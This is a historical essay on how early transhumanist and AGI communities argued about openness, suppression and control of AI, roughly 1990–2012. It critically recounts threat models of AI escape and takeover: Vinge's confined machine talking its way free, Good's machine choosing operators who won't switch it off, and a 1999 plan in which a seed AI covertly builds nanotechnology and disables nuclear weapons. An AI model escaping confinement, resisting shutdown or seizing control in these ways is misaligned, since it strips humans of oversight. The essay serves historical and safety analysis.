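# Openness and control in early AGI and transhumanist communities, from the 1990s to 2012

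## The forums, the people and the questions they argued about

Between the early 1990s and about 2012, a few hundred people argued about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to handle the full range of intellectual tasks that humans can, rather than one narrow task such as chess. They argued first on email lists and later on two blogs as well. Most of them were transhumanists, who thought people should use technology to go beyond present human limits of lifespan, body and mind. Many expected machines smarter than humans within a few decades. They disagreed about who should build such machines, whether the builders should publish their designs, and who should hold the resulting power. The same people turn up as fellow list members, colleagues and rivals, sometimes all at once.

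### Good's argument and Vinge's essay

Their common starting point was an argument the British statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

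Good wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong. It follows only if each generation of machines can find the next improvement, and improvements might get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Much of the later disagreement about speed was about this possibility.

Good had described a version of the intelligence explosion in a 1959 paper, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a history by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute from 2011 and wrote under the name lukeprog (2012). In that paper, Good already wrote that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". By 1970 he was proposing an association to study the subject and warning that people could not count on switching the machine off, since it might recommend its own operators and choose ones unlikely to do so.

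Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University, gave the community its favourite word, "Singularity", in an essay he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The community used "the Singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence together with the hard-to-predict change they expected to follow. Vinge saw four routes to it: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does the same, interfaces so close that the human user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended largely on better computer hardware, and he based his date mainly on the steady growth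 of hardware.

Vinge then argued that the obvious safeguards would fail. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a ban on such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first". A confined machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise helpful-sounding advice that set it free. He thought that built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals. That left only the freedom to set the "initial conditions", as a small push can start an avalanche. Anyone who accepted this argument had a practical reason to care who set those conditions.

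Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was born in 1979 and wrote a first essay on the Singularity at seventeen, supplied much of the remaining vocabulary. A *seed AI* is an AI that starts below human ability and is designed to improve itself repeatedly. A *hard takeoff* is a rise from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI too fast for society to respond. In the list post *Re: Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave a recipe, meant as good news, that combined a planetary computer network, some open-source seed AI code and a badly secured nanotechnology lab, after which everything would be over "before anyone has time to panic". *Friendly AI*, the subject of Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), is AI that reliably acts for human benefit, including after it has improved itself. Much of this language was new, and the glossary in one edition of *Creating Friendly AI* takes up more than forty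 pages.

### From the Extropians to LessWrong

The oldest of the forums, the Extropians email list, grew out of a magazine. Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, published the first issue of *Extropy* with a friend in 1988, in an edition of fifty copies, and the list followed in 1991. Every message and reply went to all subscribers. For its first few years the list was private and charged a fee. Burch (1998), in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures*, recalled that the early members mostly knew each other off the list. Around 1995 More's organisation, the Extropy Institute, dropped the fee, and strangers joined. Over the years the subscribers included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the cryptographer Hal Finney, the programmer Wei Dai and Yudkowsky.

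They talked about life extension, cryonics, space colonies, private law and AI. In September 1998 the list held one of its more organised debates, on Vinge's idea of the singularity. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that Hanson had invited 34 people to comment and that thirteen did. Vinge replied, and everyone then argued openly on the list for two weeks.

In October 1996 the list's manager posted its standard welcome message, which told new subscribers that the list was no place for debating the basics (McFadzean, 1996, *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*). It warned that arguments for socialised medicine were likely to be "refuted, and finally ignored", and quoted Finney's view that arguing on the list "that governments are really good for us" wasted everyone's time. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several of the members, judged in *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel,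 2000) that the vast majority were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government. He complained that they gave little thought to how the wealth from all this technology would reach anyone else. Because people who favoured state control had been told to go elsewhere, the fact that hardly anyone on the list argued for state control of AI is weak evidence about its merits.

Yudkowsky thought the Extropians were clever but idle. In April 1999 he set up a separate list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. Its announcement, Yudkowsky (1999), *LIST: Singularitarians*, described rules that contrast with the open-source enthusiasm of the same year. He approved each member personally, and posts were semi-confidential unless marked public. Because the movement needed money more than talent, he was ready to relax the standards for "any random millionaire"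 who showed an interest.

SL4 followed in February 2000. The name stands for Shock Level Four, from Yudkowsky's scale, which ranks future technologies by how startling they are. In the version that Nanotechnology Now reproduces, level one covers virtual reality, level three covers nanotechnology and human-equivalent AI, and level four is the Singularity. SL4 was for people who could discuss level four calmly, and it was unwelcoming to beginners. One of its main subjects was whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default. The list faded after a few years, and by 2011 one subscriber was proposing to close it.

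On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). Its stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. So the institute first meant to build such an AI, and only later turned mainly to safety research. It moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. The investor Peter Thiel began matching donations that winter, and in January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

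Goertzel pursued AI commercially, first as chief technology officer of Webmind, a company that tried to build a thinking machine in the late 1990s, and then through a second company, Novamente, whose code went into the open-source project OpenCog in 2008. He also popularised the name of the field. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?* he recalls asking friends for a book title less provocative than "Real AI", and getting "Artificial General Intelligence" from Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind. Goertzel learned afterwards that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. In 2004 Goertzel started the AGI list, an email list for people interested in designs for general AI, which was still receiving messages twenty years later. He was also SIAI's director of research from 2007 to 2010, although he disagreed with Yudkowsky about a good deal.

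The academic branch was the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, which Bostrom founded in 2005 and which closed in 2024. It studied large risks to humanity, including AI. Hanson was a research associate there, and in November 2006 he started the blog Overcoming Bias, on errors in human reasoning. Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily for long stretches, and in late 2008 he and Hanson used the blog to debate how suddenly AI would arrive. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts to start a community site, LessWrong, which the Oxford institute sponsored. Readers could post, comment and vote. SIAI recruited on LessWrong, and many of its visiting fellows first heard of SIAI through the site.

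### A program somebody would write

Most people in these arguments expected AI to be a program that people would write by hand. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) expected it to take "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding and architectural design" and rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. The program to surpass was Eurisko, written by the researcher Douglas Lenat, which had found new strategies in games and new circuit designs. Lenat had not released the source code, and Yudkowsky thought a thousand programmers would be playing with it if he had. Good had also thought that the builders would first need to understand more about the brain, thought, or both.

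Most of the builders saw insight as the scarce resource. Vinge gave hardware a larger role, arguing that the software would need so many false starts that it would probably come only after computers had well overtaken the brain in raw power. Yudkowsky's plan also allowed for renting supercomputers at the end.

This matters for their arguments about secrecy. If insight is the scarce resource, a finished program contains nearly all of the value. Anyone can copy it in minutes, a rival who obtains it needs only a computer, and no one can take it back. Publication gives far less to a reader without a data centre if computing power is scarce. The people on the lists were arguing about source code, the text that a programmer writes, whereas today's debate is about open weights, the published numerical parameters of a trained model, which anyone with the hardware can run and alter.

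### What open source meant in 2000

Open source means publishing a program's source code under a licence that lets anyone use, study and change it. Programmers around 2000 also saw it as a theory of how to produce good software. Their favourite text on the theory was *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997), which the programmer Eric Raymond first presented at a Linux conference in May 1997. It contrasts two ways of working. In the "cathedral", the style of most commercial software, a closed group builds carefully and releases rarely. In the "bazaar", the style of Linux, the free operating system that volunteers wrote over the internet, developers release early and often and let users find the faults. Raymond had deliberately tried the bazaar method with a mail program called fetchmail.

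The central claim of *The Cathedral and The Bazaar* was "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." University course notes on the work explain that with enough testers and co-developers, somebody will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. Linux releases came a few weeks apart on average, and sometimes a few hours apart.

Raymond's essay "The Cathedral and the Bazaar" probably appealed to Extropians because they counted "Spontaneous Order" among their five principles, and Raymond himself compared the bazaar to other self-correcting systems of selfish agents. Its influence on Yudkowsky is documented, since his plan cited the essay directly. But Raymond was writing about debugging. If a fault in a mail program loses somebody's mail, the next week's release can fix it. His theory assumes that there will be a next release, which a hard takeoff might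 not allow. It also doesn't address users who understand the program perfectly and want to do harm with it.

### Three questions

The first question was whether people who learn how to build AGI should publish what they know. Some critics of technology went further than secrecy and wanted relinquishment, which meant giving up research judged too dangerous.

People also disagreed about whether one power or many should emerge from the transition. Bostrom used *singleton* to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a government, an AI or something else. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several independent powers or AIs remain and none can overrule the rest.

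Then there was the matter of who should set the rules: governments, the researchers themselves, some body like SIAI, or nobody in particular.

Openness, many powers and light regulation often don't go together. Yudkowsky's plan of August 1999 used open-source code but ended in a takeoff that no one else would have time to contest. A government could also keep its own project secret in a world with several such projects.

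### What survives

The record is large but uneven. In August 1996, More (1996) told a subscriber in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* that no archive existed for the list's first five years and that a public one had started a couple of weeks before. The public record therefore lacks anything members wrote there about Vinge's essay when it was new. In 2012, Muehlhauser wrote that everything before 1998 was private by agreement, but Wei Dai pointed out that the archive held posts from 1996 and 1997, and Muehlhauser conceded that he had probably got the year wrong.

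Many messages survive from 1996 on. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* at first covered about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, and grew to 256,000 messages when its maker added the successor list. There is a gap of about a year and a half between the two archives. The loss of the restricted Singularitarian list matters more for this subject, because people were meant to use that list to raise what they would not discuss in public. In *Singularitarians policy*, Yudkowsky (1999) considered posting weekly summaries to the Extropians, with the names and proprietary ideas removed. The list archives also lack most of what people at Goertzel's companies said to each other about secrecy.

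The first archive averages 65 messages per author, though a few people surely wrote thousands and many wrote only a handful. Yudkowsky is the obvious example of a prolific writer. He ran two of the lists, co-founded the institute and seeded LessWrong with his own essays, so a reader who samples the archives will often meet his opinions and may take them for the community's. Memoirs can reinforce this impression. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, by a subscriber who admits to a hazy memory, dates the community's beginning to Yudkowsky's founding of SL4. But Maxwell Tabarrok, who read through the older archive for *a double feature on the extropians* in 2023, was surprised at how much of the modern argument about AI risk was already there in 1996.

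Silent readers are even harder to account for, because counts of posts miss them. Wei Dai, who had founded a separate list about the idea that all possible universes exist, reported in *everything-list and the Singularity* that many SIAI people had been following it for years.

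## Could dangerous technology be suppressed? Arguments from 1990 to 2001

The Extropians had a theory about central control before they had much to say about controlling AI. More (1991), in *Order Without Orderers*, contrasted constructed orders, which somebody designs, such as a car or a computer program, with spontaneous orders, such as a language or a market. A spontaneous order grows out of many people following the same rules, and nobody has to understand the whole. More presented respect for spontaneous order as a constraint on how transhumanists themselves should pursue their goals.

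### From spontaneous order to the open society

More, following the economist Friedrich Hayek, objected that a central planner would have to collect what billions of people know. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it at work without being able to put it into words, and by the time statistics reach the planner, the economy has changed. Prices avoid the problem by carrying the relevant information to whoever needs it. More was happy for people to plan smaller things, such as a company, within a larger, unplanned order.

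In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) told the list that Extropians had "no use for the technocratic idea of central control by self-proclaimed experts", a position he included under the principle of "Spontaneous Order". He wanted people to develop powerful technologies cautiously but expected them to judge the risks for themselves.

This is a good argument against central economic planning, but a much weaker one against banning a dangerous machine. To enforce a ban, an official needs to know where the builders are, not what everybody wants to buy. That may also be hard to find out, but for different reasons. More's market also deals with harm mainly through restitution, in which the wrongdoer compensates the victim, and this would be impossible after an accident that killed everybody.

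Subscribers raised other objections in the summer of 1996. Goertzel, whom More quoted in a reply that July, pointed out that a complex economy may have many stable solutions, and asked whether the ones it reaches are the best. In August More conceded that spontaneous processes can produce "results that themselves are inimical to spontaneous order", and gave governments as his example. Another subscriber, Sarah Marr, asked whether More was just reserving the term for outcomes that Extropians liked. More's concession is relevant to AI because free competition between laboratories could also end with one of them in charge of everything.

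A week later More announced that he would drop the principle. He wrote that few people understood it and that it seemed to imply that Extropians approved of every spontaneous order. He planned to replace it with "Self-Ownership" and thought the next version might have only four principles. That version had seven, and "Open Society" was the replacement. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) now relied less on prices than on criticism in his case against central control. He wrote, "More dangerous than bad ideas is the coercive suppression of bad ideas," and argued that central command shuts out the dissenters who would notice its mistakes.

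In the new version, More also changed the sentence about experts, now denying that they could control a society "composed of other individuals like themselves". This wording leaves open the possibility of control by a planner far more intelligent than any human, though More probably didn't intend that exception. Yudkowsky's later "Sysop", an AI that would serve as the operating system of the solar system, was such a planner.

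### Control in the 1998 debate

*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a September 1998 debate on Vinge's essay, was mostly about speed, but some contributors also discussed control. Vinge had argued in 1993 that bans would fail. Bostrom thought the makers of a superintelligence would at least choose its values. He thought that unless they made a serious mistake, it would keep the goals they gave it, even one as silly as turning the universe into park benches. David Brin, a physicist and novelist, worried that ever smaller groups were becoming able to obtain weapons of mass destruction. He put his trust in citizens holding each other to account, which requires information to flow openly.

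In a post to the list, *Re: List of Zone Barriers (Re: Vinge)*, Bostrom (1998) gave the name "singleton thesis" to the claim that a permanent singleton would form fairly soon. If that is right, suppression by anyone else matters only until the singleton forms, because after that it alone decides what people may build.

The same month, some subscribers discussed whether transhumanists' foresight gave them a large advantage. Yudkowsky replied that they had no money and no power, and that if all the Extropians worked together they would only slow things down. Den Otter, a subscriber who expected the far-sighted few to become the first superhuman beings, agreed that they had no money and concluded that everyone should get some.

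### The nanotechnology deadline

Many of these people feared nanotechnology more than AI. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described assemblers, molecular machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Runaway copies might outcompete living things. Drexler also warned that the first state with assemblers could build a decisive military force with unprecedented speed, because a factory that copies itself doubles its output with each round of copying. A lead of a few months, which had meant little in earlier arms races, might then decide the outcome.

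Drexler considered and rejected suppression. A country that banned the research would let another country finish first, and nobody knew how to verify a worldwide ban on work that could go on in small laboratories. He wanted the democracies to cooperate, stay ahead and use the lead to build defences. He also expected superhuman AI. According to Vinge, Drexler thought people could confine it and still use its results, but Vinge doubted this.

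In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) predicted that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to "a planetwide and very short war", and called its arrival the deadline that AI research had to beat. On the list in September 1999, he had argued that ordinary violence has a stable libertarian solution, in which everyone keeps the means to fight and gangs up on whoever attacks first. With nanotechnology, he argued, the first attacker might wipe out everyone else, leaving nobody to retaliate. He recommended Tom McCarthy's online paper *Molecular Nanotechnology and the World System*, which left him hoping only that a few people would escape and finish a seed AI "in sealed globes orbiting the ashes of Earth".

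Anyone who accepted the deadline had a reason to oppose any delay, even for safety. But this reasoning assumed that nanotechnology was close, that it would lead to war rather than a nervous peace, and that a hastily built AI would be less dangerous than that war. Someone who thought assemblers were fifty years away could accept everything Drexler wrote about them and still see no need to rush.

### The Nonsuppression exchange

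On 1 September 1999, subscribers to the Extropians list discussed suppression directly. One of them, Edwin Evans, had suggested that a ban on nanotechnology could work quite well, because developing it takes a lot of money and organisation, and that regulation would only get harder with time. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Principle of Nonsuppression* by quoting a different proposal, from people who called themselves Transtopians, to monitor AI research and curb it if necessary.

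Yudkowsky saw two dangers in suppression. People who feared different technologies might spend so much effort sabotaging each other that runaway nanotechnology or an insane superintelligence killed them all. The research would also continue under worse conditions. Iraq would get nanotechnology instead of the United States, or an AI project would have to work in secret, without "public supervision and error correction". The point about secrecy is an argument for openness as a safety measure, because outsiders can notice what the builders have missed. Yudkowsky didn't apply it to his own Singularitarian list, where posts were semi-confidential by default.

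Den Otter, who had written the Transtopian text, replied in *Re: Principle of Nonsuppression* (1999) that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons had been a great idea, without which "we probably wouldn't be here right now". Den Otter also argued that AI could be curbed without a government ban, which the American military would ignore anyway. Frightening the government would probably make projects tighten their security, and den Otter welcomed that because secrecy would slow them down and buy time. Yudkowsky disagreed about secrecy too, because he thought it removed a check on mistakes.

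Yudkowsky partly conceded the point about nuclear weapons. He argued that trying to suppress the creation of a technology only does more damage, but that suppressing its proliferation is right. Once Zyvex, an American nanotechnology company, had the technology, he would be "fully in favor of their immediately conquering the world" to keep it from anyone else. He thought somebody should have done the same with nuclear weapons.

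The distinction works for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large plants that inspectors can find. A program has no such bottleneck, and an assembler can make more assemblers. Den Otter saw this and concluded that because nanotechnology and AI are much harder to contain than bombs, the best way to stop them spreading is to hold them back for as long as possible. Yudkowsky could avoid that conclusion only by having the first owner take over everywhere at once, which is why his argument needed the conquest. Den Otter doubted that such a conquest would have worked even in 1945, when the United States had few bombs left and the Soviet army was enormous, and he did not trust any country with absolute power.

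Den Otter's alternative was not much better. It relied mainly on persuading individual scientists to give up dangerous work, since many of the people who built the atomic bomb later regretted it. But their regret came too late to stop the bomb, and when one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project in 1944, it continued without him. For researchers who couldn't be persuaded, den Otter half-jokingly hinted at "more drastic measures", which is the mutual sabotage Yudkowsky had warned about at the start.

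Mark, a subscriber whose employer designed computer chips, called both of them "control freaks". He wrote that programmers were years behind in using chips' existing features, so new hardware would not produce death machines within days. Yudkowsky replied that slow progress frightened him more. If nanotechnology matured all at once, its first owner could stop everyone else from getting it, but if it came in stages, several half-armed rivals would have time to fight. Mark's point still counts against the plan for conquest, because a first owner could not conquer the world without the software, and Yudkowsky admitted as much about Zyvex.

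Yudkowsky put the finished principle against suppressing technology into *The Singularitarian Principles*. He added that fear of technology spreads, so a law against nanotechnology would soon grow into a law against AI and everything else. He also thought that nobody could know which technologies would be necessary, since an AI's hardware, for example, might require nanotechnology research. He wrote that suppressing technologies was "like trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires". The principle forbade only being the first to suppress, and a project that deliberately moved against another became a fair target.

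He argued in part that the situation resembled a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose one person loves AI and fears nanotechnology, and another feels the reverse. Each would like to suppress the other's technology. If both try, they cripple the only people who have thought about the dangers, and someone less careful builds both technologies.

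That is a prisoner's dilemma only if both players prefer mutual tolerance to mutual suppression, and someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone does not. Den Otter said nearly this, arguing that sabotage would probably get everyone killed, but so would "letting you do your AI thing". Nonsuppression could keep the peace between people who thought each other's projects moderately dangerous, but it offered little to anyone who thought a project would be fatal.

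### Joy and relinquishment

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* brought the argument to a much larger audience by publishing "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy. Joy was the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, which made him hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He warned about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which for him included intelligent machines. He argued that all three could produce things that copy themselves, and that unlike nuclear weapons they required no rare materials or large facilities, so a small group with the right knowledge could do enormous harm.

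Joy concluded that people should relinquish the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He pointed out that the United States had given up biological weapons and that treaties now banned both biological and chemical ones. He wanted verification on a very large scale, and an oath by scientists and engineers to refuse dangerous work. But the precedent is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for about two decades. The main reason to doubt Joy's remedy is that, as he himself warned, the work he feared needs only knowledge, so a few programmers doing it would be even harder to detect than the Soviet programme.

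Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had worried Joy, agreed that much of the danger was real. He replied that giving up whole fields would require something close to a totalitarian state and would push the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He supported narrower limits, such as not building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He took encouragement from computer viruses, which programmers had kept in check without having to be licensed. But defences against viruses improve after each outbreak, so the example supports his case only for dangers whose first outbreak people survive.

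In his reply, "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future", More argued that no one could enforce relinquishment without authoritarian control, and that people would die waiting for new technologies that would have saved them. The second argument is important, and Joy had given it little weight. But its strength depends on how likely a technology is to kill everyone, because that risk has to be weighed against the lives the technology would save.

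John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use information technology, complained that Joy had projected advances in technology while assuming society would stay the same. They argued that institutions, markets and public reactions would shape the technologies long before they reached the state he feared. This is a serious objection if the changes take decades. But a hard takeoff, which many readers of the Extropians list expected, would give institutions no time to shape the technology.

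Joy didn't win the Extropians over. That September Goertzel described them as wanting to push every kind of technology ahead as fast as possible.

### The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*

The most careful answer to Joy from inside the community was the thirteen-page policy analysis in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, June 2001). Yudkowsky judged every policy by how it would change the relative speed of development, asking whether it would help Friendly AI more than unfriendly AI and whether it would help AI arrive before nanotechnology.

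Yudkowsky began with an example of how panic distorts choices about risk. One course of action has a 95 per cent chance of leading to a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, and an alleged 5 per cent chance of avoiding all risk. Another carries a 20 per cent risk for certain. The first course has a total risk of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86 per cent, more than four times that of the second. People may still choose it because it seems to offer a way out, and Yudkowsky thought relinquishment appealed for this reason.

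He argued that AI should come before nanotechnology, regardless of which was more dangerous. A Friendly AI would help people handle nanotechnology, but safe nanotechnology would do much less to make AI safe.

He argued that more computing power favours unfriendly AI. Faster computers let brute force replace insight in building an AI, but not in working out how to make it Friendly. On slow computers, building an AI would be the harder problem, so anyone who solved it could presumably solve Friendliness too. With enough hardware, "any good hacker may be able to do it", and eventually somebody might create an AI by accident. He expected making an AI Friendly to take less than a tenth of the programming effort of the rest, so a careful project need not fall far behind. But careless projects would have a real advantage if computers became so powerful that programmers could breed AIs by directed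 evolution instead of designing them. Humanity might then survive ten leading projects "but not a hundred".

Yudkowsky thought public awareness could bring either approval or hostility. Approval would speed up AI relative to nanotechnology, and might help charities such as SIAI catch up with companies. If academics understood Friendly AI, more projects would attempt it. Hostility would slow AI research but barely slow the development of faster computers. It would also make people think of AIs as enemies to restrain, which he considered the wrong way to design them. He concluded that Friendly AI should arrive soon after computers became fast enough for it, and marked the possible policies with plus and minus signs.

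He rated **regulation** negatively. He argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to get Friendliness right, and that a committee would overrule them with whatever sounded plausible. He expected regulators to demand unbreakable commands like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He also thought inspectors couldn't check what mattered, since a law can require code that looks modular but can't make a programmer understand modularity. He preferred informal pressure from people who could judge a project's work.

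Much of this argument depends on the claim that cleverness brings caution. His list of relevant factors includes the intelligence required to accept that Friendliness is necessary. But a clever researcher in a race may understand the danger and go ahead anyway. The argument also weakens as computers improve because, by his own account, the builders then no longer need to be brilliant. He granted that a review board would do some good if at least one leading project were less competent than the board. That is quite likely if there are many projects, and a single bad one could be enough to end the world. In 2003, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard attacked the chapter's opposition to regulation.

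Yudkowsky also held inspection to a very high standard. He rejected regulation because he thought no law could both be verifiable in court and guarantee a Friendly AI. Laws on aircraft don't guarantee safe flights either. Earlier, he had described a counter that saves and shuts down a self-improving program once it has made too many improvements without human review. He called it mundane to program and wanted it in every such system. An inspector could check for the counter, and a government could also watch who buys very large computers. The chapter considers only rules about the design of the AI's mind.

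**Relinquishment** also got a minus. Joy kept writing that "we" must give up these technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that no such "we" exists. At most, he argued, the United States and most other countries would ban AI. As computers kept getting faster, AI would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then factions, then "a lone hacker in a basement". He invited anyone who hoped to stop computer progress to try ridding the world of nuclear weapons first, as a test case.

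This is his strongest verdict if computers keep improving and AI needs only a modest number of them. If AI needs large, visible machines, a ban starts to resemble nuclear non-proliferation, which he had supported two years earlier. His test case is also unfair, because persuading nuclear powers to give up weapons they already have is harder than stopping other countries from acquiring them, which governments have done with some success.

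Yudkowsky's argument that delay would not make Friendliness any easier was weaker. Extra years of thinking might help with the theory, even though faster computers don't. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if Friendliness researchers made more progress in that time than careless builders gained from better hardware. Yudkowsky assumed that a ban would also cripple work on Friendliness by making all AI research disreputable. That is possible, but the chapter offers little evidence for this political prediction.

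**Selective support**, which means picking the technology one likes and trying to accelerate it, got the only plus. SIAI was doing this by starting its own project and urging others to adopt its theory. The great practical advantage of selective support is that it works in small amounts. A single donor can pay for a researcher right away, whereas a ban has no effect until its supporters have enough political power to pass it.

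This helps only if the support stays with Friendly AI. Money and publicity for a project that promises superhuman intelligence may also attract people who want the intelligence and don't care whether it is friendly, and a published design can speed up a careless rival as much as a careful one. The chapter discusses at length how hostile publicity would harm Friendly AI, but barely mentions that successful publicity might help other projects. The policy also doesn't prevent a race. If every faction accelerates its favourite technology without sabotaging the others, they all comply with Nonsuppression, but all the dangerous technologies arrive sooner.

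## The first plan for open-source AI and why it was dropped, 1999 to 2003

About eighteen months before he recommended selective support in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky published a plan to use open source to practise it on a large scale. By his own account, the idea came to him in the early hours of 28 April 1999, when he saw how a new programming language could lead to a self-improving AI. He announced the plan to the Extropians on 1 January 2000 in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). The announcement gave 2010 as the target date, but in the plan itself he preferred 2005 because of the nanotechnology deadline. He guessed that, if nobody intervened, nanotechnology would arrive around 2010 and AI around 2020, so he had to bring AI forward by at least ten years.

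### From a programming language to a seed AI

The plan had two lines of software. One, Flare, was to be a programming language in which the program, its data and eventually its running state were all represented in XML, a text format that lets people add labels to any item without breaking the rest. A Flare program could include notes on what its parts were for, which other programs could read. Yudkowsky wanted this because a seed AI has to understand code, including its own, before it can improve it.

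Aicore was to be the core of the AI, into which programmers would plug modules for particular subjects. Yudkowsky called these modules "domdules", short for domain modules. Someone who wanted to analyse a company's cash flow would write a module describing how cash flow behaves, and the core would supply planning, prediction and any skills it had learned elsewhere. Yudkowsky compared the core to the protocols underneath the Web, and the modules to its content.

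He expected the work to go roughly like this:

1. Developers release Flare Zero, a rough version with 50 to 80 per cent of the desired functions, within six months to a year.
2. Yudkowsky designs Aicore One, and volunteers add modules once it can do something impressive. It should at least match Lenat's Eurisko.
3. Companies adopt Aicore because it makes software cheaper to write and debug. An industry grows around it, as one had around Linux, and copies of the AI share what they learn through a "Planetary AI Pool".
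4. Aicore learns to translate programs between languages, all the way down to machine code. It can then optimise its own code.
5. A research project, Elisson, turns the best version of Aicore into a seed AI.
6. The institute rents a supercomputer for a few days, for a couple of million dollars, and runs Elisson on it.

Yudkowsky called all his development times wild guesses. He didn't expect Aicore to have many users in under four years, which left six for everything else. Eurisko stayed on people's minds for longer than the plan did, and in 2009 LessWrong argued over a proposal to recreate it, *Let’s reimplement EURISKO!*

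Anyone could have read Aicore's source code, but outsiders would have had no say in when to run the final program. The institute would rent the computer quietly. The AI, by then smarter than any human, would use a small laboratory in the institute's basement to develop nanotechnology, probably within a couple of days. Its tiny machines would then spread in secret until there were enough of them to disable the world's nuclear weapons, and the public would find out only then. The plan left the AI's goals to whoever knew most about its design, which at the start meant Yudkowsky.

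### Why the code was to be open

Yudkowsky's main reason for choosing open source was cost. He thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. Such a project would spend all its money on a few simple algorithms and the tools to write them. Open source would supply ideas and free labour, especially for testing and debugging. A good enough idea might also attract programmers to build it, whereas in a closed project it would add to the staff's work.

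He rejected venture capital on the same grounds. Investors would probably insist on owning the architecture, which he reckoned would leave him with ten full-time developers instead of one developer and a thousand volunteers. If each volunteer gave an hour a week, the thousand would put in about as much time as 25 full-time staff, more than the ten developers could, but this would help only if he could divide the work into many small pieces. His design was meant to allow this. He wrote that the open-source strategy was possible only because the core of the AI was separate from its content.

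He also wanted openness as a check on the institute's own board of directors. His worst fear was that the board would lose its nerve when the seed AI was almost ready, or start demanding laws like Asimov's. If the code was open, the engineers could threaten to take it and leave. To keep that threat believable, he wanted the institute to publish its accounts and even its salaries, and to let departing staff take the contact lists with them. He thought secrecy usually helped only the people keeping the secret, and often not even them. But this check works only in the engineers' favour, so it would also protect reckless engineers from a sensible board.

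### Steering code that anyone can copy

Anyone, not just the engineers, could copy the code and develop it in a different direction, which programmers call a fork. Yudkowsky accepted that he couldn't prevent forks, and thought that heavy-handed measures, such as extra clauses in the licence, might only provoke them. The institute would have influence rather than control. It would lead by writing the best code and by having committed Singularitarians in the top positions, partly so that nobody would back out on the day of the final run. It would also design the software to absorb whatever a rival added. If a company extended Flare with private tags, for instance, the institute could supply the same tags as a library.

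These measures are aimed at companies that might split the standard or take it over. They do not stop somebody from taking the code and removing the safeguards, which would have been substantial by the third version of Aicore. Yudkowsky thought there was a real possibility that this version would set off the Singularity by itself, and wanted it to have almost all the precautions of a finished seed AI. Yet it would have been public code, running on other people's machines. One of his own rules for dealing with large groups was to "assume that at least one will take the undesirable action you're worried about". That rule is a strong argument against publishing a nearly complete AI for anybody to download.

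He held back his detailed notes on Flare partly because he feared that someone would release a poor version and spoil the effect of the real one. He had no such worry about Aicore, because he thought anyone bright enough to build part of it without his help would also be bright enough to judge the consequences. The same assumption that clever people will be cautious weakens the policy chapter of 2001. It is even weaker here, since people can download finished code without being bright enough to write it.

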